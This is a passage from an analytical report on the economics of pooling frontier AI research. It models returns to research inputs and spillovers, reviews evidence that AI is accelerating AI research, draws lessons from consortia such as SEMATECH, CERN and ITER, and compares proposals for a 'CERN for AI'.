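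Estimates of λ are poor. *GATE* (2025), a model of the economic effects of AI automation, takes a value of about 0.4 from work on the open-source chess engine Stockfish. It lowers this to 0.14 when inputs are in dollars, because it assumes that research labour grows more slowly than spending. Its upper value is 1. Forethought uses 0.6 in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* but says it knows of no good evidence for any value. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) report in *Estimating Idea Production* that a meta-analysis of other fields, *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020), found fairly strong diminishing returns. Erdil and colleagues also warn that measures of research inputs often predict progress no better than assuming that inputs have no effect.

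### Pooling five developers

If five equal developers learn nothing from one another, each repeats the others' work, and the field advances only as fast as one developer. A pool of all five has five times the inputs of one developer, so with λ at 0.5 it advances 5^0.5, or about 2.2, times as fast. If the pool halves its spending, it has 2.5 times one developer's inputs and still advances about 1.6 times as fast.

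| λ | Pool that spends as much as before | Pool that spends half as much |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 1.3 times as fast | 1.1 |
| 0.4 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| 0.6 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 5 | 2.5 |

If λ is low, pooling is less useful for speeding up research and more useful for saving money, because a pool can cut spending without losing much speed.

Real developers do learn from one another. Let s be the share of each rival's research that a developer can use and hasn't already done itself. Each of the five then has the benefit of 1 + 4s developers' research, and a pool that spends as much as before is (5 / (1 + 4s))^λ times as fast. With λ at 0.5:

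| Usable share of rivals' research, s | Pool that spends as much as before | Pool that spends half as much |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2 times as fast | 1.6 |
| 25% | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| 75% | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 0.7 |

If all findings spill over and no work is repeated, the five already work as one, so pooling would not speed up research. If s is above 37.5%, a pool that halves its spending makes slower progress than the race, whatever λ is.

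The real case is somewhere in the middle. If the duplicated share is between 20% and 50%, the upper limit on s falls between 80% and 50%, even without secrecy. Secrecy lowers s further, since rivals can often reproduce a successful method within months but rarely learn which methods failed. Anthropic evidently believes it knows things its rivals don't. When METR assessed its research in autumn 2026, the company removed information that it said could accelerate other developers.

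If s is between 25% and 50%, which is only a guess, and λ is between 0.4 and 0.6, a pool that spent as much as before would be about 1.2 to 1.7 times as fast as the separate developers. At half the spending, it would be at most about 10% slower. These figures assume that the pool is as well run as the companies it replaces.

### How long would the speed-up last?

A faster project also uses up the easier ideas sooner. The model that Erdil and colleagues study, which the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995, allows for this:

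speed = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ,

where A is how good the methods already are, I is inputs and θ is a constant. When β is above zero, each improvement makes the next one harder to find.

Ho and Whitfill estimate that after ChatGPT's release, OpenAI's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. They give compute two-thirds of the weight, which implies that combined inputs grew about 3.2-fold a year. At that rate, one developer would have five times its present inputs in 1.4 years. In the Jones model, the lead of a pool that started with five times the inputs of a developer that learned nothing from its rivals would therefore level off at about 1.4 years. With λ at 0.5, the pool would progress 2.2 times as fast at first, about 1.5 times as fast after a year and 1.2 times as fast after two years, if both kept expanding at the same rate.

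If developers can already use 25% to 50% of their rivals' research, the pool's eventual lead shrinks to between five and ten months. The value of λ affects how quickly the pool gains this lead but not its size. The lead would be larger if inputs grew more slowly. If they grew only 1.5-fold a year, because money or electricity ran short, a fivefold increase would be worth about four years of growth, so pooling would matter much more.

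### Can compute replace researchers?

Companies might pool their chips but keep their own staff. The benefit would then depend on how well compute can replace researchers.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) studied how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of compute and staff between 2014 and 2024, as compute became cheaper relative to wages. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage change in the ratio of compute to staff when their relative price changes by 1%. An elasticity above one means that each can largely replace the other, while zero means that they are useful only in fixed proportions.

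The paper's main model gives 2.58. A second model counts how many experiments near the size of a frontier model a company could run and gives −0.10, indistinguishable from zero. The results differ because a unit of compute became cheaper while a frontier-sized experiment became more expensive.

Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations. They also had to assume that research compute, excluding training, was always a third of training compute. This makes the number of possible frontier-sized experiments the same every year, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls the findings inconclusive.

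If compute and researchers can't easily replace each other, a fixed stock of chips limits research speed however many researchers a project has. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson calculates this limit using economists' estimates, made elsewhere, of how easily one can replace the other. With unlimited researchers, the limit ranges from twice to about 100 times today's speed, depending on the estimate.

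A middle position comes from Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, which assumes that

speed = constant × labour^0.55 × compute^0.45.

With the same staff, five times the compute would make research 2.1 times as fast (5^0.45). Redwood Research considers exponents from 0.3 to 0.7 plausible for compute, which would put the speedup between 1.6 and 3.1 times. The formula's labour term measures how fast each person works. Hiring more people adds less than making each person faster, so the formula would exaggerate the benefit of combining five companies' staff.

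### What could a larger organisation lose?

A pool would have to agree on which experiments to run, which data to use and whom to promote, which could delay its work. If s is 50% and λ is 0.5, the pool would be 29% faster, but it would lose that entire advantage if the time between experiments rose from seven days to nine. Making every step take 10% longer would reduce speed by 9%, while leaving a tenth of the inputs idle would reduce it by only about 5%.

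Nobody has published a good measurement of how size affects decisions at AI companies. Some evidence suggests that running more work at once causes delays even without managers. In *AgentRxiv*, each paper took about 7% longer when three groups of AI agents worked in parallel, because they competed for the same computing resources. Chips are also hard to combine. SpaceX had trouble linking one of its own data centres to the others, and a pool would have to combine Google's chips with Nvidia's and Amazon's.

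A pool could weaken the incentive to spend on research. In the earlier contest, where the prize is 10√S billion dollars, five rivals spend $81 billion in total. If they instead shared the prize equally and each chose its own contribution, a company would receive only a fifth of what its spending adds to the prize. Companies would stop contributing once the total reached $1 billion, even though $25 billion would be best for the five together. A pool would therefore need binding contributions and a way to check them. Even then, it could become complacent without a rival about to release something better, and customers who wanted it to improve might have nowhere else to take their business.

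### Parallel approaches

Rival companies can also try different approaches independently. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, a RAND research memorandum for the US Air Force, the economist Richard Nelson (1959) argued that parallel projects make most sense when the advance is large, nobody knows which approach is best and prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system. Developers can then start several approaches, learn from the early results and continue only with the most promising. Nelson developed the argument in a well-known 1961 article.

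Suppose each design for a system has an equal chance of costing $1 billion or $2 billion, and a $50 million prototype reveals which. Choosing a design blindly costs $1.5 billion on average. Building three prototypes at once lowers the average to about $1.21 billion, including the prototypes, if the builder then picks a cheap design, or an untested one when all three are expensive. A fourth prototype would cost more than it saved. Testing designs one at a time would be cheaper still, but slower.

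Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, finds that it pays to support more approaches when success is worth more and when each approach is less likely to work. The same pattern appears in a simple case where each attempt costs $1 billion and attempts succeed or fail independently:

| Chance that each attempt works | Best number if success is worth $20 billion | Best number if it is worth $100 billion |
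|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 22 |
| 30% | 6 | 10 |
| 60% | 3 | 5 |
| 90% | 2 | 2 |

A pool with one set of managers might miss a good idea that at least one of several separate companies would have tried. Suppose an unfashionable idea has a 20% chance of winning over any one set of managers. If five companies decide independently, the chance that at least one tries it is 67%, compared with 20% for the pool. A pool could reduce this risk by giving several teams their own budgets and the right to ignore the majority, but it would then keep some of the duplicated work it was meant to remove.

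Competition doesn't guarantee the right number of attempts either. *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* finds that competing firms may duplicate more research than uncertainty justifies. Even when they can discover different things, too many firms may enter and produce more knowledge than is worth the cost.

Nelson's conditions fit early AI research better than they fit final training runs. Small experiments cost much less than training a frontier model, so a pool could test many ideas and pay for only one or two large runs. But some methods work well only at large scale, and the pool might drop them after a small test.

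### Open publication in China

The nearest thing to pooled frontier research is in China. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax have released the weights of many of their models, usually with reports on how they trained them, and they use one another's work. DeepSeek published a reinforcement learning method called GRPO in 2024, and Alibaba used it to train Qwen3. Moonshot gave Kimi K2 a design similar to DeepSeek-V3's. The American researcher Keller Jordan developed Muon, a method for adjusting a model's parameters during training, in public. Moonshot showed how to train large models with it, and Z.ai then used it for GLM-4.5.

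Chinese companies own just over 5% of the world's AI compute, but the best open-weight models, mostly Chinese, have stayed about four months behind the best closed ones. If λ were 0.5, a group with a tenth of the leaders' inputs and no help from them would work at about a third of their speed and keep falling further behind. The steady gap suggests that the Chinese developers gain a lot from research that others funded.

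Much of that research may be American, since the Chinese companies also study closed models and, according to American developers and agencies, distil them. We therefore can't tell from their progress alone how much they owe to sharing with one another. We would also need to know how they would have done without closed models to learn from.

Publishing research also hasn't removed the need for experiments. MiniMax and Z.ai still spent more than three-quarters of their research compute on work other than final training runs. Each company runs its own projects on its own chips, so this is evidence about sharing findings more than about pooling compute. It suggests that companies can build on one another's methods without joint management, while still choosing their own research projects.

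### Does automated research make a larger pool more useful?

A company that gets five times the chips can't quickly hire five times as many good researchers. In Redwood Research's formula, five times the compute with the same human staff makes research 2.1 times as fast. If AI did all the work of the staff, the extra chips could also run five times as many AI researchers, and research could be up to five times as fast. The real figure would be lower, because many AI researchers working in parallel are less useful than one working faster, and copies of the same model may be especially likely to try the same ideas.

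METR's assessment is the best public evidence on how much AI already contributes. Its staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data. On their main measure, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

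METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. That analysis is the part most relevant to a compute pool.

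Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that doubling the pace of AI progress would take about ten times as much research labour. Training compute accounts for part of each model's improvement, so if it grows no faster than before, methods have to improve two to three times as fast. If labour and experiments matter equally and experiment compute is unchanged, labour has to rise by the square of that, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten because ideas have become harder to find. This is like giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes, and Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have achieved it by hiring any number of people. On this view, combining five companies' human researchers would help much less than giving all of them the best AI.

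Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, attributes more of the acceleration to compute. If AI makes researchers more productive, Anthropic has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. Tadepalli estimates that, after accounting for this, AI's share of the acceleration is less than half. The reasoning is plausible, but it relies on Anthropic's incentives, and outsiders can't check what the company did. If Tadepalli is right, a pool's extra compute would be more valuable than METR's 80% figure implies.

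AI models doing research can also use compute to get more from each experiment. In *TasteVal* (2026), Claude Opus 5.0 found improvements that saved more training compute when it spent more tokens thinking. When it thought the most, using at least 200,000 tokens between experiments unless the current one finished first, it did about as well as the newer Opus 5.5. A developer short of chips for experiments could therefore make up for some of the shortage by having its models think longer, though this thinking also uses chips.

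The size of a compute pool will probably matter more as AI takes over research, whether or not thinking can replace experiments. If it can't, progress is limited by experiments, which need compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) studies an extreme case in which growth in METR's time horizons is proportional to growth in compute. If thinking can replace experiments, the pool can use its chips to run more AI researchers.

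A large pool could gain even more if each improvement in AI sped up research enough to bring the next one sooner without extra chips or staff. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this would require research productivity to rise by at least 15% for each point on Epoch AI's capabilities index. They roughly estimate that the gain has been 9% per point since coding agents arrived, though they think it has been increasing. A pool's lead would level off below the 15% threshold, as in the Jones model, but could keep growing above it, and a few months' advantage might then become hard for anyone outside the pool to overcome.

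## What happened when rivals shared research in other industries?

Companies that compete for the same customers have often done research together. *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988) gives the standard model of how this affects their spending. In the model, two firms first do research that lowers their production costs, then compete for sales. Research that lowers a firm's own cost per unit by x also lowers its rival's by βx. The spillover β is 0 if the rival learns nothing and 1 if it gains as much as the firm that did the research.

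A firm that sets its own research budget ignores the effect on its rival. Its research lowers its own costs, which takes sales from the rival, but the spillover lowers the rival's costs too. The net change in the rival's sales is proportional to 2β − 1, where β is the spillover rate, so sales fall if β is below one-half and rise if it is above. Firms that set budgets jointly to maximize their combined profit take this effect into account, so they do less research than separate firms when β is below one-half and more when it is above.

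Suppose the firms sell identical products at a price of a − bQ, where Q is total sales. Each unit costs A to make before any research, and lowering that cost by x takes γx²/2 of research spending. Each firm's own research then lowers its costs by

(a − A)(2 − β) / [4.5bγ − (2 − β)(1 + β)]

if they set budgets separately, and by

(a − A)(1 + β) / [4.5bγ − (1 + β)²]

if they set them jointly. With a at $200, A at $100, b at 1 and γ at 4, the results are:

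| Spillover, β | Separate budgets | Joint budgets | Best for society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $12.50 | $5.88 | $14.29 |
| 0.25 | $11.07 | $7.60 | $19.42 |
| 0.5 | $9.52 | $9.52 | $26.09 |
| 0.75 | $7.91 | $11.72 | $35.44 |
| 1 | $6.25 | $14.29 | $50.00 |

The firms always do less research than would be best for society, partly because this model, unlike the race models, has no prize for finishing first. If they agreed on sales as well as research budgets, they would do more research, but customers would be worse off. When β is 1, the firms sell 75 units in total with separate budgets, 86 with joint budgets, and 67 if they also set sales together.

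The table describes agreements about budgets, with β fixed. Sharing results raises β, up to 1 in a fully integrated laboratory, as d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) point out in a correction to the paper. Suppose the two firms start with no spillovers and then share everything. If each still sets its own budget, it does half as much research, enough to cut costs by $6.25 instead of $12.50. Because each firm also uses the other's results, both firms' costs still fall by $12.50, for a quarter of the money. If they also set budgets jointly, they spend about 30% more than at the start and their costs fall by $28.57.

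The threshold stays at one-half with five firms, if nothing else in the model changes. We guessed earlier that an AI developer can use 25% to 50% of its rivals' research. If that range approximates β, a joint decision on budgets alone would probably reduce AI research, and developers would have to share results to speed it up. But the model assumes that firms' findings never overlap, so we need actual cases to see the effect of removing duplicated work.

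### SEMATECH

In 1987, 14 American chip makers that were losing ground to Japan formed SEMATECH, a research consortium based in Austin, Texas. Each paid 1% of its annual chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. The Defense Department paid just under half of the roughly $200 million annual budget. More than half of the 400 technical staff were on loan from members.

SEMATECH's members pooled work on manufacturing methods and equipment. One early target was to shrink the lines etched on silicon from 0.80 to 0.25 microns. SEMATECH didn't design or sell chips, and its members kept competing and doing their own research.

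In *High-tech R&D subsidies*, Irwin and Klenow (1996) tested two explanations for the consortium. If the consortium committed members to research that each would otherwise have left to the others, their total research spending could rise by up to 1% of sales. If it let them stop repeating one another's work, their spending should fall. They compared six members with 65 other companies from 1970 to 1993 and found that membership lowered research spending by roughly 1.4% of sales.

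For those six members in 1991, that was about $300 million, or 12% of what they would otherwise have spent. This counts the fees they paid to SEMATECH but not the government's contribution of up to $100 million, so the saving in total resources was nearer $200 million, or 8%. Irwin and Klenow couldn't tell whether members became more productive, because each company's productivity varied too much from year to year.

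Even the saving is uncertain. Flamm and Wang reran the analysis in *SEMATECH Revisited* and found serious reporting errors. One estimate, published as a fall of 1.04 percentage points, came out at 0.01. Another, which gave larger companies more weight, stayed at 1.53. The comparison group was also poor, since 12 of the 71 companies weren't directly involved in making or designing semiconductors. They added 46 companies and five more years of data, but the estimates remained imprecise and changed with the method. They concluded that SEMATECH probably reduced its members' research spending somewhat.

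Lower spending would also be an incomplete measure of success. Suppose two companies each need the same preliminary research, which costs $60 million, before starting a $50 million project that would earn $100 million. Neither would start alone, because the total cost would be $110 million. If they split the cost of the preliminary research, each spends $80 million in total and both go ahead. Their combined research spending rises from zero to $160 million, and each company gains $20 million. The same could happen in AI if sharing the cost of common research made more of each developer's own projects worthwhile.

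SEMATECH's members kept paying after government funding ended in 1996, and paid more than before, which is stronger evidence that the consortium was useful. But LSI Logic, Micron and Harris had left by early 1993, complaining that it had shifted from developing manufacturing processes to funding equipment makers. In 1991, about $130 million of its $233 million budget went to projects with equipment makers.

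### Japan's chip consortium and the Fifth Generation

SEMATECH's founders were partly copying Japan. In the late 1970s Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba took part in the VLSI project, on very-large-scale integrated circuits. It cost about 73 billion yen, of which the government paid 29 billion, according to METI, Japan's economy ministry. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan puts the investment at 110 billion. Researchers from the five rivals and a state laboratory worked together in one building, on topics on which the companies didn't compete.

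Japanese companies took the lead in 64K memory chips soon afterwards, according to the Computer History Museum's *1978*. This doesn't prove the project was the cause, since there is no similar group of companies that stayed out to compare them with. But Fujimura (2009), in *Semiconductor Consortia in Japan*, gives a plausible reason why it helped. At the time, how fine a circuit could be depended almost entirely on the lithography machine that printed it onto the silicon. The companies could improve that machine together without sharing the rest of their manufacturing methods.

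Japan's government launched the much more ambitious Fifth Generation computer project in 1982 to build a new kind of computer for AI, and spent more than 50 billion yen on it over ten years. Researchers on loan from the leading computer companies worked at a central institute, mostly on machines that used many processors at once to draw logical conclusions. They built working prototypes, but ordinary computers improved so quickly that customers had little reason to buy specialised ones. The project trained researchers and gave its software away, but it didn't produce the new computer industry its planners wanted.

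Both projects had an agreed goal and a shared laboratory, and their members expected to compete afterwards. The VLSI project improved a tool that every member already needed, while the Fifth Generation project chose the design of a future product before anyone knew whether it would sell. A company that makes this mistake alone can be overtaken by a rival with a better design, but most of the likely rivals in Japan were members of the Fifth Generation project.

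Two famous projects are a poor guide to the average result. *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?* (Branstetter and Sakakibara) studied about 145 consortia that the Japanese government sponsored between 1980 and 1992. It compared participants' patents in each consortium's field with those of similar companies that hadn't joined. In the strictest comparison, taking part raised patenting by about 5%.

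Consortia did better when they focused on basic research and when their members worked on similar technologies, which makes spillovers larger. They did somewhat worse when members sold competing products, though this result was less certain. Participants' patenting tended to level off late in a consortium's life and then rise after it ended. Many consortia owned the patents from their research, so members had a reason to hold discoveries back until they could patent them alone.

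Even pooled projects can duplicate each other's work. Fujimura describes two later Japanese chip consortia, MIRAI and Selete, that worked in the same building. MIRAI was supposed to study new insulating materials, and Selete the transistors made with them. But the best material and the best transistor structure depend on each other, so the two consortia ran nearly the same research. Their researchers learned of each other's results mainly at open seminars and academic meetings.

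### The race for the human genome

The Human Genome Project, an international public effort, began in 1990 and aimed to finish by 2005. Its laboratories could divide the work in advance because each could sequence a different part of the genome. From 1996 they had to publish new sequences within 24 hours, and their main output was free data, so they had no finished product to compete over.

In May 1998 a new company, Celera, announced that it would sequence the human genome within three years. The public project then moved its deadline up to 2003 and decided to release a rough draft first. Both published drafts in February 2001. Celera stopped there, and the public project declared the sequence complete in April 2003.

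The race may therefore have brought the result forward by up to two years, although sequencing technology was also improving and nobody knows how fast the public project would have gone alone. The public project spent about $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars, and Celera spent roughly $300 million. Even if all of Celera's work was duplicated, it added only about a tenth to the public project's cost.

Celera also restricted how others used its data. In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, Williams (2010) studied 1,682 genes that only Celera had sequenced by 2001, about 6% of the total. Drug companies paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access to Celera's data, and anyone who wanted to develop a product from one of these genes had to negotiate a licence. The restrictions on each gene ended when the public project sequenced it too, in 2002 or 2003.

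By 2009, scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers about each of these genes, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in 2001. Laboratories had developed diagnostic tests from 3% of them, compared with 5.4% of the others. Part of the gap existed because the public project had prioritized genes of known medical value. Williams allowed for this in several ways, such as comparing Celera genes whose restrictions ended at different times. After these adjustments, she estimated that the restrictions reduced later research and product development by 20% to 30%.

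Williams's figures allow a rough comparison of the harm and benefit of Celera's entry, though Williams didn't measure whether it was good or bad overall. Celera held 1,047 genes for about one year and 635 for about two, or 2,317 gene-years. Williams's results are consistent with a year's research being permanently lost for each extra year a gene was restricted. If that much was lost for every gene-year and all genes were equally valuable, finishing all 27,882 genes one month sooner would have made up for the loss.

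This is a point in favour of racing, but the circumstances were unusual. The public project was certain to release everything by 2003, whatever Celera did. If both competitors had been companies, the restrictions could have lasted much longer and covered every gene.

### Faster but worse work in structural biology

Structural biologists work out the shapes of proteins, and the first team to publish gets most of the credit. Teams usually keep their work secret until they publish, when most journals require them to deposit their results in a public database. They choose their own targets and have no common goal.

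In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used this database to study how competition affects quality. They predicted how many citations each protein structure would attract, using only facts known before the work began. Teams were 60% more likely to race for structures at the 90th percentile of predicted citations than for those at the 10th. They also finished the higher-ranked structures more than two months faster, but those structures scored about 0.7 standard deviations lower on objective measures of quality.

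To check whether important proteins were just harder to study, Hill and Stein looked at publicly funded groups whose job was to cover a wide range of proteins and who cared less about being first. Among these groups, quality fell less as a structure's importance rose. In a separate experiment, researchers from several fields said they would work faster and do fewer checks if they believed a project was very competitive.

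Later teams eventually made up for most of the lost quality, but they usually had to run an entirely new experiment. Hill and Stein estimate that these replications, at about $120,000 each, have cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971, or $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion with a wider range of assumptions. The duplicated share leaves out this cost of racing, because the second experiment is necessary only when the first team has rushed.

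The teams rushed even though losing wasn't a disaster. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, an earlier draft by the same economists, Hill and Stein (2023), found that losing a race made a team only 2.6% less likely to publish. AI developers also keep much of their business when they come second, but they may still cut corners to come first.

### CERN and ITER

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is the usual example of a successful shared facility. Its member states contribute mostly money, roughly in proportion to their national income, and a single management runs the site. Its largest machine, the Large Hadron Collider, was approved in the mid-1990s with a budget of 2.6 billion Swiss francs and was due to start in 2005. A 2001 review found that the accelerator would cost about 480 million francs more. It first ran in September 2008, broke down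 within days and restarted in late 2009.

CERN's Large Hadron Collider was several years late, but in 2012 it found the Higgs boson, the particle it was built to look for. CERN deliberately duplicated some of the work by having two large teams, ATLAS and CMS, search for the particle independently with separate detectors. The teams shared the expensive accelerator but competed for scientific credit, and each could check the other's result.

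ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in southern France, has gone much worse. The European Union, China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States agreed to build it in 2006. They expected construction to cost about €5 billion and the first test to happen in 2016. Cost estimates have since passed €20 billion. Under a plan presented in 2024, research would begin in 2034 and full fusion experiments in 2039. Comparing the 2016 and 2034 dates slightly exaggerates the delay, because the machine planned for 2034 would be more complete than the one promised for 2016.

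ITER's members agreed on the scientific goal, but each also wanted its own industry to learn how to build a fusion reactor. They therefore contribute mostly parts instead of money, and several countries make pieces of the same component. For example, South Korea and Europe make sections of the vacuum vessel that have to fit together in France. When sections arrived with faulty dimensions, repairs delayed assembly.

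Building a fusion reactor is also harder than building another accelerator, which CERN had decades of experience doing. We can't tell from two projects how much of the difference comes from how they were organised. Still, if each company in a shared AI project insisted on contributing its own chips and software, the project would have ITER's problem of making the parts fit.

### How similar is frontier AI?

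The projects differed in what the partners shared and in what happened afterwards:

| Project | What the partners shared | Agreed goal? | Competition afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEMATECH | A facility and early research | At first, then disputed | In chip sales |
| VLSI project | A laboratory and early research | Yes | In chip sales |
| Fifth Generation | An institute and prototype computers | Yes | Expected, in computer sales |
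| Human Genome Project | Finished data | Yes | None over the data itself |
| Structural biology | Data, after publication | No | For scientific credit |
| CERN | A facility | Yes | For scientific credit |
| ITER | A facility, built from members' parts | Yes | Members may build rival reactors |

The frontier developers are most like the chip makers, which also did similar research to one another and sold to the same customers. American developers face Chinese competition, as SEMATECH's members faced Japanese competition, which could make it easier for them to agree to cooperate with each other. They also share suppliers and could work together on making large groups of chips more reliable without revealing how they train their models.

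But chip makers could separate their manufacturing methods from their designs. A company that learned to etch finer lines still had to design a chip that people wanted. In AI, a better training method can improve the product directly, so a developer that shares it gives away more of its advantage. The evidence from Japan suggests that consortia of close competitors gain less. The companies' delayed patents show how members can keep their best ideas out of a shared project.

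AI also has no obvious shared target like a complete genome or a 0.25-micron line. Developers could agree on a target for a narrow problem, such as halving the energy used in training. But the work of building a more capable model is much harder to divide up in advance, and the methods that look best today may not work in five years. That uncertainty makes frontier AI more like the Fifth Generation project than the Human Genome Project.

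The chip consortia were also small compared with what their members spent. SEMATECH's annual budget was less than a tenth of what six of its members alone spent on research. A fee of 1% of sales would raise about $1.1 billion a year from Anthropic and OpenAI together, based on their sales in the third quarter of 2026. That is little more than 1% of the $88 billion the five frontier developers may be spending on research compute this year. SEMATECH is a reasonable precedent for a modest consortium that develops common tools, but a weak one for pooling most of the developers' research.

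CERN is a precedent for a larger shared effort, and it has inspired proposals for a "CERN for AI". But CERN's member governments don't sell what its physicists discover, so they lose no revenue when the findings are published. A frontier AI developer that published its findings would be helping its rivals win its customers.

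## What shared AI projects have been proposed or built?

Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of the AI industry, proposed a "CERN for AI" at a summit in Geneva in 2017. People have since used the name for very different plans, and the Geneva Centre for Security Policy calls the idea ambiguous. A catalogue by the Simon Institute, a Geneva think tank, lists 14 proposals and three existing projects under that label. Some would build frontier models jointly. Others would give European researchers more compute, set up a public alternative to commercial developers, or test models for safety. Marcus has continued to argue for a version devoted to AI safety.

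A shared project's effect on the cost of racing depends more on what the partners share than on what the project is called. They can share chips, a trained model that each partner then adapts, or a whole research programme.

### Shared chips

Europe already shares some AI hardware through EuroHPC, a partnership between the EU and European governments. Its eight supercomputers had about 32,000 AI chips in 2024, mostly older types, according to *CERN for AI* by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues. Germany's Jupiter supercomputer has since added 24,000. The EU also plans five "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 AI chips each. Its InvestAI programme includes €20 billion for them, according to the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank.

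Sharing saves chips if the users would otherwise leave their own idle. Ten laboratories that each need 1,000 chips for three months a year would need 10,000 in total if each had its own, but only 2,500 if they took turns. Frontier developers would gain less, because they have enough work to keep their chips busy all year. Sharing hardware also doesn't reduce duplicated research, since each user brings its own project.

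The European Commission has described the gigafactories as "akin to a CERN for AI". The AI researchers Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens disagree in *The European Commission is playing with words*, published by Science|Business. They point out that CERN has its own treaty, purely public funding that lasts for decades, and one main site where scientists from all its member countries work together.

### Three detailed plans

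*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes a partnership of mid-sized powers. Writing for the Centre for Future Generations, Juijn and colleagues proposed a European research institution, and *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) sets out how to run it.

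The philosopher William MacAskill makes the most far-reaching proposal in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. MacAskill models the project on Intelsat, the international consortium that built the first global network of communications satellites in the 1960s.

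| | Oxford blueprint | CERN for AI | Intelsat for AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What members share | Mainly a base model | A research programme | All their frontier training |
| Members | Countries other than the US and China with strong AI research | EU and EEA countries, the UK, Switzerland and Canada | The US and eight allies at first |
| Cost | Tens of billions of dollars | €30–35 billion over three years | Possibly over $1 trillion for one training run |
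| Compute | Members' public supercomputers and planned gigafactories | 200,000 Nvidia GB200 superchips at one to five sites | Data centres in the founding countries, half of them in the US |
| Who decides | Governments oversee, appointed leaders manage | A board of governments, with votes partly weighted by investment | Governments, with votes weighted by equity |
| Who uses the models | Members' companies and public services, probably under licence | Anyone at first, but only licensed companies once models become riskier | Members, with restricted access for other cooperating countries |

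The cost forecasts behind these plans differ widely. Abecassis and colleagues expect the most expensive training run to cost $6.6 billion in 2028 and that cost to grow 2.4-fold a year, which would bring it to about $38 billion in 2030. MacAskill expects $1 trillion by the end of the decade, perhaps because his figure includes the whole data centre.

### A base model for mid-sized countries

The case for the Oxford blueprint starts from the cost of training, which is the same however many countries use the model. Abecassis and colleagues expect a leading compute cluster to cost $20.6 billion in 2028. If five countries each bought one for a national champion, they would pay $103 billion in total. With a shared base model, companies in each country could concentrate on adapting it for local languages, hospitals or factories while still competing for customers.

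The members would start far behind the US in compute. The G7 countries other than the US had 79,000 H100-equivalents in October 2025, compared with 1,079,000 in the US, according to the list of known computing clusters that Abecassis and colleagues use. The list covers only part of the world's compute, but the gap is too large for missing clusters to explain it. According to the blueprint, the members can't feasibly match American spending in the short term but might make up for it with better methods, as DeepSeek did. But DeepSeek also learned a lot from the leaders, so its success doesn't show that a late starter could keep up without them.

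Abecassis and colleagues also hope to attract researchers home. They report that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the US and China. Someone born in France who has spent 20 years in California would count, so the figure doesn't show how many would move back.

Governments could avoid most of these costs by using open-weight models or buying access to closed ones. Abecassis and colleagues answer that a foreign supplier could cut off access, and that security agencies may stop companies from releasing the best open-weight models. These are serious reasons to accept the extra cost of an independent model, but the partnership saves money only if its members would otherwise have trained several models of their own.

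### What €31.5 billion would buy

Juijn and colleagues estimate that the institution they propose would cost €31.5 billion over three years. Chips account for €13 billion, buildings and cooling for €6.5 billion, networking for €5 billion and 3,000 staff for €4.5 billion. The rest is energy and other running costs. (Under their stated assumptions, energy would cost about €0.9 billion, not the €1.5 billion they list, but this changes the total by only 2%.) The Centre for Future Generations gives a round figure of €35 billion in its summary.

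Each GB200 superchip contains two B200 chips, so 200,000 superchips would come to about a million H100-equivalents, roughly what Meta Superintelligence Labs was using at the end of 2025. The institution would need about 0.6 gigawatts of power, including cooling. Juijn and colleagues chose this size to be competitive in 2026, but forecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic each to have about ten times as much power by the end of that year.

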